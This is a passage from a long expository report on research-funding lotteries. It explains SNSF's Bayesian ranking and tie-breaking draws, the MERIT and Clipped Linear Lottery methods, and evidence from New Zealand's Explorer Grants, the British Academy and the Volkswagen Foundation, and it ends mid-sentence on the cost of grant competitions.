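In the simplest design, reviewers decide only whether each application is good enough to fund. The funder rejects those that are not and picks the winners at random from the rest, each with an equal chance. If 100 people apply for 20 grants and 60 applications pass, each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, list New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy among the funders that use this design.

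Reviewers save time by not ranking the applications that pass, but the funder loses whatever the reviewers knew about the differences between those applications. Suppose the scores of 100 applications follow a bell curve. The 20 with the best scores would average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, whereas 20 drawn at random from the best 60 would average only 0.64. A stricter threshold reduces this loss. If only 30 applications passed, the 20 drawn would average 1.16.

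The results can also be hard to defend. If two applications enter the lottery, one can win and the other lose even though every reviewer preferred the loser. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) argue that a funder should never reject an application while funding a clearly worse one, a requirement they call "ex post validity".

The threshold also creates a new dividing line lower down the ranking. An application that barely passes has a one-in-three chance of funding, while one that barely fails has none. Reviewers may place this line more consistently than a funding line, because they are better at telling weak applications from good ones than good ones from very good ones. But whether an application close to the threshold passes still depends on who reviewed it.

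### The Swiss pilot and its extension

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses a funding-line lottery, in which chance affects only applications near the line. It first tried this between 2018 and 2020 in Postdoc.Mobility, a fellowship that pays recent PhDs to spend two years in a research group abroad. A panel discussed the applications that were still undecided after two referees' scores and agreed on a funding line. If the panel could not choose between the applications around the line, it could draw lots.

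SNSF made drawing lots an option in all its schemes from 2021. According to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, panels had found some applications too similar to separate on objective criteria. SNSF worried that if evaluators had to choose anyway, unconscious bias might sway them, for example about an applicant's background or a project's risk. In March 2021 it drew lots in its main project scheme for the first time, for 9 of the 278 applications in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering.

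For the draw, staff write each application's number on a piece of paper and put it in an opaque capsule. Someone then takes the capsules one by one from a clear bowl, and the order of the draw sets the ranking. SNSF films the process and tells applicants in their decision letter if lots decided the outcome. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court had ruled in 2011 that random decisions must be transparent and credible.

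At first, panels judged for themselves which applications were too close to separate. In April 2022, SNSF adopted a single procedure for nearly all its schemes, described in its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*. Panel members now vote individually on a scale from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) and see each other's votes only after everyone has voted. A statistical method called Bayesian ranking then orders the applications and identifies those that may enter a draw. A committee separate from the panel decides where the funding line falls.

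### How the Bayesian ranking works

*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. One reason for it is that simple averages can mislead when panel members miss some votes, usually because of a conflict of interest. Suppose four members give an application a 7 and a fifth, who is always two points harsher, gives it a 5. The average is 6.6. If the harsh member misses the vote on an equally good application, that application averages 7.0 and ranks higher only because the harsh member was absent.

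The model corrects for this by adding a term for leniency to the sum that underlies the ICC:

vote = average of all votes + quality of the application + leniency of the panel member + noise

A harsh member has negative leniency. The model lets a member's leniency vary somewhat between applications, but because each member votes only once per application, that variation is indistinguishable from noise. The ranking uses only the quality term.

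A Bayesian model starts with assumptions about which values are plausible and then uses the data to revise them. Heyard and colleagues assumed, for example, that about 95% of panel members would have an average leniency within one point of the norm. The model produces a range of quality values for each application, some more probable than others, rather than a single value. An application might be third best in one plausible set of values and sixth best in another.

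The expected rank is the average of these possible ranks. One can also calculate it by comparing each application with every other:

expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other applications, of the probability that the other one is at least as good

Suppose there are three applications, A, B and C. B has a 30% chance of being better than A, C has a 10% chance of being better than A, and C has a 20% chance of being better than B. A's expected rank is 1 plus the chances that B and C are better than it, or 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4. In the same way, B's is 1 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.9, and C's is 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7. The expected ranks of A and B differ by only 0.5, so the votes are only weak evidence that A is better than B.

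SNSF can then form the draw group in three steps:

1. It counts down the list to the last application it can afford. That application's expected rank becomes the provisional funding line.
2. For each application, it calculates a 50% credible interval, the range of ranks that has a 50% probability, under the model, of containing the true rank.
3. It funds the applications whose intervals lie entirely above the line and rejects those whose intervals lie entirely below it. The applications whose intervals include the line enter a draw for the remaining places, unless there is enough money for all of them.

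Statisticians use 95% intervals more often than 50% intervals, but 95% intervals are much wider and would put many more applications into the draw. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval a "political choice" that keeps the draw small. If the interval leaves out a quarter of the probability at each end, SNSF can fund an application outright even when its estimated chance of belonging below the line is almost 25%.

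### The February 2020 fellowships

Heyard and colleagues tested the method on the Postdoc.Mobility applications from February 2020. Of 181 applications, the panels had discussed 79, and there was money for 32 of those. The table gives the method's recommendations from the first version of the paper, not the actual funding decisions.

| Panel | Members | Submitted | Discussed | Places left | Funded outright | Chosen by lot |
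|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 14 | 23 | 11 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Social sciences | 14 | 38 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 of 2 |
| Biology | 26 | 35 | 18 | 8 | 8 | None |
| Medicine | 17 | 35 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 29 | 50 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All | 100 | 181 | 79 | 32 | 27 | 5 of 10 |

Three of the five panels would have needed draws, involving 10 of the 79 discussed applications. Luck probably decided the outcome of more applications than that, judging by how many results changed when Bieri and colleagues replaced the discussion in the same scheme.

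The draw groups are small partly because of the 50% intervals and partly because the panels were large. A single vote had a reliability of 0.31 to 0.50. If every member had voted on every application, the Spearman–Brown formula would give the average vote a reliability of 0.87 to 0.96, far higher than that of the average of three or four independent reviews.

The panels met remotely and members could not see each other's scores, but they had all heard the same discussion before they voted. The credible intervals therefore leave out any errors that a panel's members share. To include those errors, SNSF would need a second panel to judge some of the same applications, or at least votes cast before the discussion.

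### How often SNSF draws lots

Under SNSF's *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025), the Bayesian ranking still defines the draw group if the funding line falls among applications of similar quality. However, the committee does not have to draw lots and may decide to fund none of the group, according to *Evaluation procedure*, SNSF's guide for applicants.

The SNSF has used lots for only a small share of its decisions. *An almost fair system under stress*, an undated article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, puts the share at 4.5% of project applications so far. The article discusses ChatGPT as a new tool, so the figure probably covers only the first few years of drawing lots. The share was similar, at 3%, in the first project draw in March 2021.

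Some panel members said that scores were bunching near the top of the nine-point scale, and feared that more applications would become impossible to separate and go to the draw. CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024) analysed 3,137 applications submitted since 2022 and found the concern "largely unfounded".

The model helps explain why. If every panel member used only half as much of the scale, the real differences between applications and the noise would both shrink by half, so about the same number of intervals would include the funding line. Bunching should put more applications into the lottery only if members stop recording differences they can see, for example by giving an 8 to two applications they would otherwise have scored 7 and 8.

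### MERIT

Goldberg and colleagues (2025) object that the Swiss method's own model does not justify drawing lots. If a funder trusts the model, it can calculate the expected quality of every possible set of winners. A lottery's expected result is an average over the sets it might choose, and at least one of those sets must be at least as good as the average. The funder can therefore do at least as well by choosing that set directly. This means that uncertainty about quality is not enough to justify a draw, but it does not affect SNSF's argument about bias, because the model does not include bias.

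Their alternative, MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k), is for funders who don't trust any such model. The funder gives each application a range of plausible quality, such as the range from its lowest to its highest score. If two ranges overlap, either application might be better, but if one lies entirely above the other, the application with the higher range is better. The funder then sets each application's chance of funding to maximise the expected number of truly best applications it funds under the least favourable ranking the ranges allow.

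Suppose a funder has one grant and four applications, scored on a nine-point scale where 9 is best. Application A has a range of 7 to 9, B has 4 to 8, and C and D both have 3 to 6. Only A or B can be the best application, because A's whole range is above those of C and D. If the funder chose A, it would fund the wrong application if B were better. If it drew lots between A and B, it would have a 50% chance of funding the better one, whichever that is.

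If there are two grants, A is certainly among the best two applications, since only B could beat it. The other could be B, C or D, so the funder supports A outright and gives each of the others a one-in-three chance. Under any possible ranking, it then funds an average of 1.33 of the best two. If it chose A and B outright, it might fund only one of the best two.

B's chance has fallen from one half to one third because the funder found money for another grant. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid such a drop and also achieve the best worst-case result. The Swiss method has the same flaw. When Goldberg and colleagues applied it to SNSF's project data from 2020, some applicants' chances fell from 0.75 to 0.52 as the number of grants rose from 89 to 90, because the funding line moved into a larger group of overlapping intervals.

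The example also shows that MERIT takes into account whether ranges overlap but not how far. B's range reaches 8 and the ranges of C and D stop at 6, but all three get the same chance. In larger competitions the chances vary, because some applications have more rivals clearly above or below them.

The calculation is harder with hundreds of applications because they can be ranked in so many ways. The program starts with a few possible rankings and finds the best selection chances for them. It then searches for the ranking under which those chances do worst, adds it to the problem and solves again. A final step moves any remaining chance from clearly worse applications to clearly better ones, so MERIT always meets the ex post validity requirement. With more than 11,000 entries, it took less than five minutes on a laptop.

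How the funder builds the ranges may matter more than which method it uses. With the Swiss credible intervals for SNSF's 353 project applications, the Swiss method would fund 99 outright and choose 7 of the next 13 by lottery, while MERIT would fund 100 outright and choose 6 of the next 12. But when Goldberg and colleagues built ranges that let each missing vote take any value from the lowest score to the highest, both methods put 27% of applications into the lottery.

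They also simulated reviews for which they knew the true quality of each application. MERIT, the Swiss method and a plain ranking that corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers all found about the same share of the best applications. A ranking by uncorrected average scores did much worse. That suggests a funder could gain more from correcting scores than from drawing lots, but the correction was unusually valuable in this simulation because differences in harshness caused 80% of the variance in scores among reviewers of the same application. The Norwegian data suggest that these differences cause little of the disagreement between real reviewers.

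As expected, MERIT did better than the other methods at funding the best applications in the worst case, which it was designed to do. However, it assumes all grants are the same size, and it is harder to explain to applicants than a draw from a bowl.

### The Clipped Linear Lottery

In all the lotteries described so far, a small change in one score can greatly change several candidates' chances, even though a draw is supposed to make small differences in scores matter less. Suppose two awards are available, one candidate wins outright, and two others each have a 50% chance of the second award. If one reviewer gives a fourth candidate an extra point, that candidate may join the draw. Their chance would then rise from zero to 33%, and the other two candidates' chances would fall from 50% to 33%.

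Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, measured how large these jumps can be. They used real scores from SNSF's project scheme and from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and searched for the one-point change in a single review that had the greatest effect. The table gives the largest change in any applicant's chance of winning when 10% of applicants win.

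| Data | Swiss method | MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| SNSF projects, 2020 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| NeurIPS, 2024 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| ICLR, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

They repeated the test with success rates of one third and one half. The largest change was above 0.3 in 17 of the 18 combinations of data, method and success rate. The exception was MERIT on the ICLR data with a success rate of one third.

These are worst cases, and a typical one-point change would probably have much less effect. The researchers also built the intervals by leaving out one reviewer at a time, so the figures for the Swiss method don't describe SNSF's procedure, which uses credible intervals. An ordinary ranking is even less stable, because one point near the funding line can change an applicant's chance of funding from 0 to 1, though this is only slightly worse than a change of 0.92.

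In the Clipped Linear Lottery, the chance of winning rises steadily with the average score. The funder puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and chooses a slope, which determines how quickly the chance rises. It multiplies each score by the slope and adds the same constant to each, then clips results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The funder sets the constant so that the clipped chances add up to the number of places.

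In the paper's example, four candidates compete for two places, with a slope of 2 and a constant of −0.6. The scores in the table are calculated from these figures.

| Candidate | Average score | After multiplying by 2 | After subtracting 0.6 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 or less | 0.6 or less | 0 or less | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 or more | 1.6 or more | 1 or more | 1 |

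The chances add up to 2, but four separate draws might produce one winner or three. The funder can avoid this with a single random number. It lays the chances end to end on a line, so candidate 2 occupies 0 to 0.2, candidate 3 occupies 0.2 to 1, and candidate 4 occupies 1 to 2. It picks a random point between 0 and 1 and another one unit further along. The first point selects candidate 2 one time in five and candidate 3 otherwise, while the second always selects candidate 4.

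If candidate 2's average rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the chances would add up to 2.2 with the same constant, so the constant has to fall. If candidate 4 scored well enough to keep a chance of 1, candidate 2's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and candidate 3's falls from 0.8 to 0.7. A small change in a score cannot produce a large change in anyone's chances.

The Clipped Linear Lottery depends on the score scale much more than MERIT does. It assumes that the difference between a 5 and a 6 matters as much as the difference between an 8 and a 9. It also uses the same slope whether or not reviewers agreed on an application, and it does not correct for harsh reviewers unless the funder adjusts the scores first. With a slope of 2, a clearly better application can lose to a worse one unless their scores differ by at least 0.5, or half of the scale. Goldberg and colleagues tested the method only on existing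 and simulated scores, so how panels and applicants would react is unknown.

### Stability and expected quality

A funder can make its lottery as stable as it likes by choosing a flatter slope, but then more places go to applicants with lower scores. A completely flat slope gives everyone the same chance regardless of their reviews, while the steepest possible slope turns the lottery into an ordinary ranking.

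Goldberg and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on the cost. If a share p of applicants win, the winners' average score is lower than under an ordinary ranking by no more than:

largest loss per winner = (1 − p) / (4 × slope)

Suppose 20% of applicants win and each application has five reviews on a six-point scale. One point is a fifth of the scale, so changing one review by a point moves the average by 0.04 of the scale. With a slope of 2, that change can alter any applicant's chance of winning by at most 0.08, and the winners' average score falls by at most 0.10 of the scale, or half a point. Doubling the slope doubles the largest possible change in chance to 0.16 and halves the largest loss in score to 0.05. Any equally stable method would have a worst-case loss of at least 80% of the corresponding limit, so none could do much better.

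The formula gives the loss for the worst possible set of scores, and the usual loss should be much smaller. The next table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that 100 people apply for 20 grants. The last column shows how far the winners' average score exceeds the whole pool's, as a percentage of the same gap under an ordinary ranking. For the Clipped Linear Lottery, an applicant's chance of winning rises from 0 to 1 over one standard deviation of scores.

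| Method | Funded outright | Drawn | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 20 | None | 100% |
| Narrow funding-line lottery | 15 | 5 of the next 10 | 98% |
| Clipped Linear Lottery | About 8 | About 12 of the next 27, with rising chances | 96% |
| Wide funding-line lottery | 8 | 12 of the next 27, with equal chances | 88% |
| Threshold lottery | None | 20 of the best 60 | 46% |
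| Lottery among all applicants | None | 20 of 100 | 0% |

A draw confined to a few applications near the funding line barely lowers expected quality, and SNSF's draws are narrower than the narrow lottery in the table. If a funder includes more applicants, expected quality depends heavily on the chances it gives them. The Clipped Linear Lottery and the wide funding-line lottery include about the same 27 applicants, but the funding-line lottery loses three times as much expected quality because it gives them equal chances regardless of their scores.

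If errors in the scores also follow a bell curve, these percentages are the same for true quality, however reliable the reviews are. Lower reliability shrinks every method's improvement by the same proportion, so using a draw instead of a ranking lowers the winners' average true quality by a smaller absolute amount when reviewers disagree more. At a mean-score reliability of 0.5, the winners' true quality would average 0.99 standard deviations above the pool's average under an ordinary ranking, 0.97 under the narrow draw and 0.46 under the threshold lottery.

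## What happened at funders that draw lots

New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy both use threshold lotteries, but their thresholds are very different. About one application in five passed in New Zealand between 2013 and 2019, while about three in five pass at the British Academy.

### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major government funder to allocate research money by lottery. Since 2013 it has offered Explorer Grants of NZ$150,000 for up to two years to support ideas that might transform a field but are too untested for its other schemes. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) puts the scheme at 2% of the council's annual spending.

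Applicants describe their idea in six pages without naming themselves. In the years that Liu and colleagues studied, three panel members each voted yes or no on whether the idea was potentially transformative and whether the project was viable. An application with at least two yes votes entered the draw. Staff then gave each one a random number in a spreadsheet and funded them from the smallest number up until the money ran out.

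| Year | Applications | Rejected by the panel | Lost the draw | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 |

The panels made 91% of the rejections, so the draw decided much less than the scheme's reputation suggests. In 2016 and 2018 the council could fund every application that passed and had no need to draw lots. If the yes votes worked like a cutoff on a score, the bell-curve calculation implies that the scheme kept about 85% of the improvement that an ordinary ranking would have given. For a scheme like the British Academy's, where roughly 60% of applications pass and 18% win, the same calculation gives about 44%.

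Under a strict threshold, an applicant's success depends partly on who reviews the application. If the combined judgement of three panel members had a reliability of 0.5, a second panel would have passed fewer than half of the applications that the first panel passed. A yes-or-no vote gives less information than a score, so the true share may be lower.

Liu and colleagues, some of whom worked for the council, invited all 325 people who had applied by 2019 to answer a survey. Of the 126 who replied (39%), 63% thought a random draw was an acceptable way to allocate Explorer Grants, 25% did not and 12% were unsure. For other types of grant, 40% thought it would be acceptable and 37% did not. Ten respondents suggested that for those grants the council should fund outstanding applications directly and draw lots among the rest.

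Support for the lottery depended on how applicants had fared. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 78% of the winners who replied found the draw acceptable, compared with 44% of those the panel had rejected. Winners were also much more likely to reply (61% compared with 24%). If every group had replied at the same rate, support among these applicants would have been about 50%, rather than the 55% recorded. The 2019 applicants answered before they knew their results, and 37 of the 50 who replied (74%) were in favour. All of these people had chosen to apply to a scheme they could have known used a lottery, so researchers in general may be less supportive.

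Applicants estimated that they spent a median of ten days on the application. Three quarters said the lottery made no difference to how long they spent, 16% said they spent less time and 5% said they spent more. This makes sense because only 22% of applications passed the panel, and those that did had a 65% chance of funding (see table), so applicants still had good reason to polish their proposals.

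The scheme was still running in 2026. According to the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), a majority of three assessors must now agree that a project meets three criteria, the third of which is that it is likely to advance Māori health. In previous years, only applications with unanimous support went straight into the draw, and a committee discussed some of the others. The council dropped the committee meeting for 2026, so applicants no longer receive feedback from the committee.

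The guidelines also give the council's governing body the final decision, which takes into account government priorities and the balance of the council's funding. The random order is therefore formally a recommendation. If the governing body passed over a project that had won the draw, the selection would no longer be fully random.

The 2026 round made at least 15 awards, equal to the scheme's total for 2019. The University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) reports seven awards to Auckland, and the University of Otago announced another eight.

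### The British Academy's small grants

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began its lottery trial in 2022. Its Small Research Grants cover up to £10,000 of research expenses over two years and are awarded twice a year. Assessors judge the proposal, the applicant's record, the method, the timescale and the costs. Every application that passes enters the draw, including the strongest.

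The British Academy's trial was due to end in 2025, but the Academy extended it to 2028. It announced the extension in *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), giving the more varied mix of winners as a main reason and saying that it needed more time to see what research the grants produced. It had also begun to use lots for its seed funding for early-career researchers.

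The clearest change is in the number of applicants. The Academy received about 600 applications per round before the trial and over 1,100 in the latest round before the extension. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, used difference-in-differences to compare the change in applications to the small grants with the change in applications to the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships, which had not switched to a lottery. They found about 500 additional applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

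This comparison is better than a before-and-after count because it allows for trends that affect all the Academy's schemes. But the Academy did not randomly assign applicants or rounds to the old and new procedures. The comparison is valid only if, without the change, applications to the small grants would have followed the same trend as applications to the fellowships. They might not have, since someone seeking £10,000 for expenses may respond to different pressures from someone seeking a salary. Emond also runs the Academy's research awards, so the study is not fully independent.

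The mix of winners also changed, as the table below shows. The first two rows use the Academy's own figures. The third uses interim results the Academy gave to a newspaper, reported in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The last column uses these shares to compare each group's success rate with that of all other applicants.

| Group | Share of applications | Share of awards | Success rate relative to others |
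|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% before, 19% after | 11% before, 17% after | 83% before, 87% after |
| Black or Black British | 3% before, 4% after | 2% before, 3% after | 66% before, 74% after |
| All non-white applicants | 25% before, 35% after | 19% before, 34% after | 70% before, 96% after |

A group can win a larger share of awards because more of its members apply or because those who apply succeed more often. For Asian applicants, nearly all of the increase came from more applications. If their relative success rate had stayed at 83%, the larger number of applicants would still have raised their share of awards from 11% to about 16%, or about five of the six percentage points gained. By the same calculation, the applicant pool accounts for eight or nine of the 15 points gained by all non-white applicants, and selection accounts for the rest. Hetan Shah, the Academy's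 chief executive, told the newspaper that he had not expected the lottery to change who applied.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Asian and Black researchers' combined share of awards rose from 13% to 20%. For the newspaper's totals to be right, the remaining non-white groups' share of awards would have had to rise from 6% to 14%, while their share of applications rose only from 9% to 12%. The figures may cover different rounds or classify people differently. The evidence that more people from ethnic minorities applied is therefore stronger than the evidence that those who applied were treated more equally.

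The draw can't favour any group, except by chance. If Asian applicants still win less often than others, either they have been unlucky in the draw or assessors have judged a smaller share of them to be above the threshold. The Academy could show which by publishing the pass rate for each group.

The institutional changes were smaller. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial show greater* (2023) reported the scheme's first awards to researchers at several institutions, including Abertay University and the Alan Turing Institute. But the share of awards going to independent researchers and institutions outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85% to 87%. With about 1,000 awards in each period, chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in five.

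The Academy also wanted to reduce its assessors' work. Emond, quoted on the SmartyGrants website (Schulz 2024), said assessors had spent a "significant" amount of time at the final stage on "very fine distinctions" between applications. The lottery removed that stage, but assessors still read every application, and there are now about twice as many. Their total work has fallen only if the old final stage took longer than reading the extra applications does. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, says the trial has reduced the burden on reviewers, but the Academy's announcement gives no figures for hours worked.

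The total work of applying to the British Academy has probably increased, because many more people now compete for a similar number of grants. In mid-2024, 27% of about 900 applications succeeded. In a 2025 round, the Academy made 212 awards from 1,200 applications (18%), and in the 2025–26 round the success rate was 19%. If 60% of applications qualify for the draw, an applicant's chance in it has fallen from about 45% to about 30%.

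The British Academy lets applicants who lose the draw resubmit their proposal once unchanged, though it may not pass the threshold the second time. This saves them some writing, but assessors have to read the same proposal again. Under the Academy's *Small Research Grants 2026 Scheme Guidance*, unsuccessful applicants in the 2026 round or later must miss a full round before they resubmit.

The lottery now lets the Academy give every unsuccessful applicant a reason. It tells those who failed the threshold which criteria they did not meet, and tells those who lost the draw that their application was fundable. In New Zealand, by contrast, the council has stopped giving feedback. Shah said, on what he described as anecdotal evidence, that early-career researchers found it easier to tell their departments that they had passed the quality test but missed out in the lottery.

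### The Volkswagen Foundation's comparison

Neither scheme can show whether a panel would have picked better projects, because their assessors do not rank the applications that pass. The Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! programme offers a more direct test. Between 2013 and 2021, it funded 183 of more than 5,000 applications, giving up to €120,000 each to risky projects in the natural sciences, life sciences and engineering.

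From 2017, the foundation chose projects both by jury and by lottery. According to Knoke's article for the foundation, *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 anonymous proposals per round. A jury decided which of them were eligible for funding, then chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation put all the eligible proposals into a lottery drum, including those the jury had already chosen, and drew the same number.

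The foundation kept the jury's choices in the lottery, so the drawn projects were a random sample of everything the jury considered fundable. They therefore show what the foundation would have got from a threshold lottery. Drawing only from the projects the jury had passed over would have biased the comparison against the lottery.

The two groups produced similar results. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the programme, told Knoke that 60% of projects in each group led to publications and that the groups did not differ in patent applications. In a later talk, she also reported similar effects on careers and further funding. The talk is summarised in *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) by DORA, an organisation that campaigns to change how research is assessed.

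These results are encouraging for the lottery, but they are not strong evidence that the jury chose no better than the lottery did. After the first lottery, the Volkswagen Foundation planned to use the procedure in three more calls. Four rounds with 15 to 20 projects per group would give a total of 60 to 80 per group. At that size, the margin of error on the difference between two publication rates of 60% is about 15 to 18 percentage points.

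A competent jury might easily have made a smaller difference than that. Suppose its judgements of the eligible proposals correlated at 0.16 with later output, the figure in the earlier worked example for applications of similar quality. If 60% of all eligible projects would lead to a publication, about 68% of the quarter the jury liked best would do so. To have an 80% chance of detecting this eight-point gap, the foundation would have needed about 560 projects in each group, three times as many as the whole programme funded.

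Whether a project led to a publication is also a crude measure for a programme meant to support daring ideas. Projects chosen by lottery and projects chosen by a jury could produce the same number of papers but differ in how often they lead to a major discovery. Such discoveries are rare, so comparing how often they occur would take an even larger sample.

The foundation also reports that the lottery made its grantees more diverse. Women led one in six funded projects before 2017 and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applicants. Knoke attributes the rise to the lottery giving early-career researchers a better chance, since more of them are women. But a change of this size could be due to chance, however the 183 projects were split between the two periods. More women also applied in the final rounds, so the comparison has the same problem as the British Academy's, though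 Bischler described the applicant pool as largely unchanged overall.

People who took part mostly liked the procedure. Dagmar Simon and Martina Röbbecke, whom the foundation hired to study the programme, surveyed its grantees. Of the respondents, 92% said that partial lotteries promote equal opportunity and 88% said that they avoid conflicts of interest and unconscious bias. Most also thought it essential that a jury had checked the proposals first. The survey covered only people who had won money, and in New Zealand winners were much more favourable than losers. According to Bischler, however, the foundation received no complaints from applicants, and jury members who initially had doubts came to support the lottery.

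Winning by chance also did not seem to hurt grantees. One professor said his university treated grants awarded by lot the same as other grants. Simon thought this was mainly because of the Volkswagen Foundation's reputation, and that grants from a less well-known funder might have been received differently.

### Other schemes

Several other funders use lots in at least one scheme, and they differ mainly in how much they leave to chance. Some draw lots only when applications at the funding line have the same rating. Wikipedia's article *Funding by lottery* includes the UK's Natural Environment Research Council, the Research Council of Norway, Science Foundation Ireland and the Swiss National Science Foundation in this group. The table also uses lists by Goldberg and colleagues and by Knoke and Schulz, as well as *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?* (should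 lotteries partly replace funding decisions?) by Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel (2023). Each scheme is known to have used or planned a draw by the date shown, but may have started earlier.

| Funder | Scheme | In use by | Role of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Environment Research Council (UK) | A small trial | 2022 | Breaks ties |
| Science for Technological Innovation (New Zealand) | Seed projects | 2023 | Partial lottery |
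| Austrian Science Fund | 1000 Ideas | 2024 | Partial lottery |
| Science Foundation Ireland | Innovate for Ireland | 2024 | Breaks ties |
| Formas (Sweden) | Explore | 2025 | Partial lottery |
| Research Council of Norway | Some calls | Unknown | Breaks ties |
| Agency for Transfer and Innovation (Germany) | Innovation Sprints | Unknown | Partial lottery |

There is little published evidence about how these schemes have worked. Where lots only break ties, there may never be much, because a funder that draws lots for a handful of applications a year learns almost nothing from comparing winners with losers.

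Goldberg and colleagues also list a German funding line that reverses the usual order, drawing lots first and sending only the drawn applications to reviewers. Researchers found that this was associated with more women among those funded and with lower estimated costs. The lower costs make sense because reviewers never see most of the applications. But strong and weak applications are equally likely to be eliminated in the draw, so the funder loses many of its best applicants before anyone reads their proposals.

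### What funders have yet to measure

Mutz and colleagues noted in 2023 that most publications on funding lotteries were theoretical and that studies of the lotteries' effects were especially scarce. Funders have since published more about who applies and who wins, but still very little about the research they funded. They do not agree on what to record. Stafford, of the Research on Research Institute, listed a project to develop a "core outcome set" for partial lotteries, a standard list of results for every trial to report, in the December 2024 talk *A Partial History of Partial Randomisation*.

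A funder that draws lots could use the draw to measure how much a grant helps the person who gets it. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so the funder can compare their later careers without the complications of a regression discontinuity. New Zealand's scheme is too small for this. Between 2013 and 2019, the five rounds in which anyone lost the draw had 37 winners and 30 losers. With those numbers, a comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which would be a very large effect for a single grant.

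If 60% of applications still qualify for the British Academy's draw, its two most recent rounds would include about 450 winners and 1,000 losers, enough to detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between the two groups. Researchers at the University of Oxford are asking applicants for permission to collect data on their past and future research. The results will be less reliable if many people refuse, particularly if losers refuse more often than winners.

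The Academy's data can't show whether reviewers could have chosen better than the draw did, because its assessors record only whether an application passes. A funder could ask them to score the applications that pass, hide the scores, draw the winners at random and check years later whether the higher-scoring winners had done better work. This would avoid a problem with the NIH studies, which could follow only projects that mostly had good scores. Scoring would take some of the time that the lottery was supposed to save assessors, but the funder would need to do it for only a few rounds.

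No funder seems to have randomly assigned whole groups of applications to a lottery or to ordinary review, which would be the best way to compare the total work each requires. Such a trial could measure the hours applicants, assessors and staff spend on each. It could not easily measure the effect on who applies, because applicants would have to know which system they faced before deciding whether to apply. A funder could measure that effect by randomly choosing which subjects or regions use the lottery in a given year and announcing the choice before applications open.

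## Arguments for and against drawing lots

Low agreement among reviewers does not justify a lottery on its own, although advocates of drawing lots usually start from it. If scores contain any information about quality, the highest-scoring applications will on average be better than a random sample from the same group. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) raised this objection to the Swiss method. For a funder that trusts its model of the scores, the objection applies whether the goal is average quality or the chance of a single breakthrough.

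How much quality a funder loses by drawing lots depends on how well the scores measure the quality of the applications in the draw. Suppose a funder has 20 borderline applications and money for 10. In the table, scores and true quality are both assumed to follow a bell curve within this group.

| Correlation between score and quality in the group | Winners among the truly better ten, by score | Winners among the truly better ten, by lot | Average quality lost by drawing (standard deviations) |
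|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the funder also supports 90 stronger applications outright, the loss averaged over all 100 grants is only a tenth of these figures.

In practice, review scores near the funding line may correlate only weakly with later results. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) describes two studies of grants from the NIH institute for heart, lung and blood research. In the first, which covered 6,873 grants, a randomly chosen grant that led to a highly cited paper had a better review percentile than a randomly chosen grant that did not only about 52% of the time. The second was a natural experiment in which economic stimulus money let the institute fund 165 projects that had missed its line. Their citations per million dollars did not differ detectably from those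 of 458 projects that met it. Neither study shows that scores near the line are worthless, but both suggest that a lottery limited to applications near the line would do little harm. Such a lottery would still need some other benefit to be worth having.

### Time spent on applications

Competition for grants can waste a lot of research time even when reviewers judge well, according to Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. In their model, each researcher has an idea of a certain scientific value and decides how strong a proposal to write. Stronger proposals take more work, but less so if the idea is good. The researcher chooses the strength that maximises:

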